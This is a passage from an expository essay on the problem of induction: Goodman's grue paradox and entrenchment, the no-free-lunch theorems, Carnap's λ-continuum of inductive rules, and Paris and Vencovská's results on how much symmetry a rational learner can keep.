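
Learning from experience raises a deeper problem, because the choice of words affects what a learner should expect. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why we may conclude from many green emeralds that the next will be green. He defined the word "grue" to apply to things examined before some future date t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, the first one examined after t will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

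Suppose a purely formal rule takes a list of sentences, "emerald 1 is X", "emerald 2 is X" and so on, and predicts whether the next emerald is X. The rule is renaming-invariant because it treats X as a label. If it predicts "green" from a list of green emeralds, it must predict "grue" when we describe the same emeralds as grue. These predictions are incompatible, even though the observations are the same. To avoid this, the rule must use information about X beyond the pattern of the sentences.

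An obvious objection is that "grue" refers to a date and "green" doesn't. Goodman answered with a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein replied in 1960 that we can see that something is green without knowing the date, but not that it is grue. That is a good reason for people to prefer "green", but it comes from facts about human eyesight, so it doesn't defend a rule based only on the form of sentences.

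Goodman's solution was to project "entrenched" predicates, which are those that people have often used in earlier predictions, either directly or through other words for the same things. "Green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has none. A German speaker's "grün" shares the record of "green" because it applies to the same things. A policy that uses this record depends on names, and on Goodman's view it should. Alternatively, we could put the record into the input, as database theorists do with the order of ages, and then rename freely. An obfuscated task that replaces "green" with a random string and omits the record removes evidence that a good learner would use.

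Entrenchment is a clearer explanation of which predictions people make than of why those predictions should come true. W. V. Quine suggested in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that natural selection gave us a sense of similarity that suits the world, since creatures with a bad one tended to die before they could reproduce. But all that selection happened before t, when a sense of similarity based on "grue" would have worked equally well.

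### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems give Goodman's problem a mathematical form. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learning algorithm has the same expected error on unseen cases when averaged over all possible ways of labelling the cases. For example, suppose there are two cases, a and b, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner sees that a is labelled 1. Two labellings remain possible, one with 0 for b and one with 1, and any prediction about b is right for one and wrong for the other.

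The symmetry here exchanges 0 and 1 at b alone. It maps the set of four labellings to itself and doesn't change what the learner saw. "Green" and "grue" are related in the same way, since replacing one by the other exchanges green and blue only for emeralds that nobody has examined yet. An ordinary renaming would exchange the two colours in the observed cases as well, so this exchange is not one. The theorem about fully connected networks in the previous section depended on a similar partial exchange, of two symbols in one position but not the other.

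In a related result from 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that all search algorithms do equally well on average over a class of functions exactly when the class is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values of any function in the class among its points gives a function that is also in the class. The theorem counts only the points that an algorithm tries, and assumes that it never tries a point twice. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, a or b, and the class contains both possibilities. Opening a first takes one step if the prize is there and two if it isn't, for an average of 1.5. Opening b first has the same average. If we remove the possibility that the prize is in b, the class is no longer closed, and opening a first is better.

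Prediction is easy in the same example, because anyone who opens box a and finds it empty knows that the prize is in b. Treating the names of the boxes alike therefore doesn't prevent learning. Learning becomes impossible only if the contents of an unopened box could change without affecting anything else.

The usual reply to these theorems is that not all possible functions occur equally often in the world. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint pointed out that few classes of functions are closed under permutation. For functions with the values 0 and 1, the closed classes make up 7 of the 15 non-empty classes on two points, 15 of 255 on three points, and 31 of 65,535 on four. However, we can't infer from these counts which class we face.

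Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, offered evidence that real data have much shorter descriptions than random data would, and that neural networks also favor simplicity. This is a good explanation of why the same kind of network succeeds at so many tasks, but it doesn't settle Goodman's case, because the length of a description depends on the language. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of symbols to any description, which matters little for a large body of data. But the definition of "grue" is only a few symbols long, so a change of language can make "grue" simpler than "green".

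### How much symmetry can induction keep?

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to derive rules of induction from symmetry. In the middle of the twentieth century, he developed a family of rules for predicting which of m types the next object will belong to. If nⱼ of the n objects seen so far were of type j, the probability that the next one is of type j is

(nⱼ + λ/m)/(n + λ),

where λ is a positive number that sets how slowly the rule learns. With two types and λ = 2, this is a rule that Laplace proposed in the eighteenth century. After ten green emeralds and no blue ones, it gives green a probability of 11/12.

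The rule keeps two useful symmetries. Exchanging the names of individual emeralds doesn't change its predictions. Exchanging "green" and "blue" everywhere exchanges their probabilities, so after ten blue emeralds the rule gives blue a probability of 11/12. The rule starts out treating the colours alike and comes to favour one of them, just as a training method that treats all names alike can produce a policy that treats them differently.

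The rule can't also be invariant under swapping green and blue for unexamined emeralds only. That swap doesn't change the evidence, so a rule invariant under it would have to assign green and blue a probability of one half each, however many examined emeralds were green, by the same argument as in the lemma about automorphisms. To learn anything, we have to decide that emeralds are interchangeable with respect to green but not with respect to grue.

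Some milder symmetries also rule out useful inferences. Suppose that stones are green or blue and heavy or light, which makes four types, and that we allow any permutation of the types. After ten heavy green stones, exchanging "light green" with "light blue" leaves the evidence unchanged, so the two types must be equally likely. With λ = 4, Carnap's rule gives heavy green a probability of 11/14 and each of the other types 1/14. If we then learn that the next stone is light, the chance that it is green is only one half, although every stone so far was green. The rule doesn't let us use the colour of heavy stones to predict the colour of light ones. We can make room for that inference by allowing only permutations that exchange the two colours throughout, the two weights throughout, or the pair of colours with the pair of weights.

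In *Symmetry's End?* (2011), Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská studied the extreme case, asking which rules respect every transformation that preserves the logical relations between sentences. When each predicate describes one object at a time, only one rule does. After a single object has been observed, that rule assigns probability 1 to every other object being exactly like it.

To see why, suppose the only objects are emeralds and each is green or blue. Take the description "emerald 1 is green and emerald 2 is blue", and call its probability p. It covers two cases, one in which emerald 3 is green and one in which it is blue. The description and both cases can all be divided in this way without end, so logical relations alone don't distinguish the description from either case. For each case, some permitted transformation turns the description into it, so each case must also have probability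 p. But the probabilities of the two cases add up to p, so p = 2p, and p is zero. The same argument applies to every description that mentions both colours, but not to "all emeralds are green", which can't be divided because it settles the colour of every emerald.

So too much symmetry can make a learner ignore all evidence or jump to a conclusion after one observation, depending on which transformations we allow. Paris and Vencovská concluded that symmetry in this very broad sense can't by itself be a foundation for rational probabilities. Induction can keep the symmetries that swap the names of individuals, or swap properties, consistently throughout the evidence and the prediction, as long as we know nothing else that distinguishes those individuals or properties. Real colours seldom meet that condition. For example, a geologist knows that chromium makes emeralds green, and would expect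 the next one to be green after seeing far fewer than ten.
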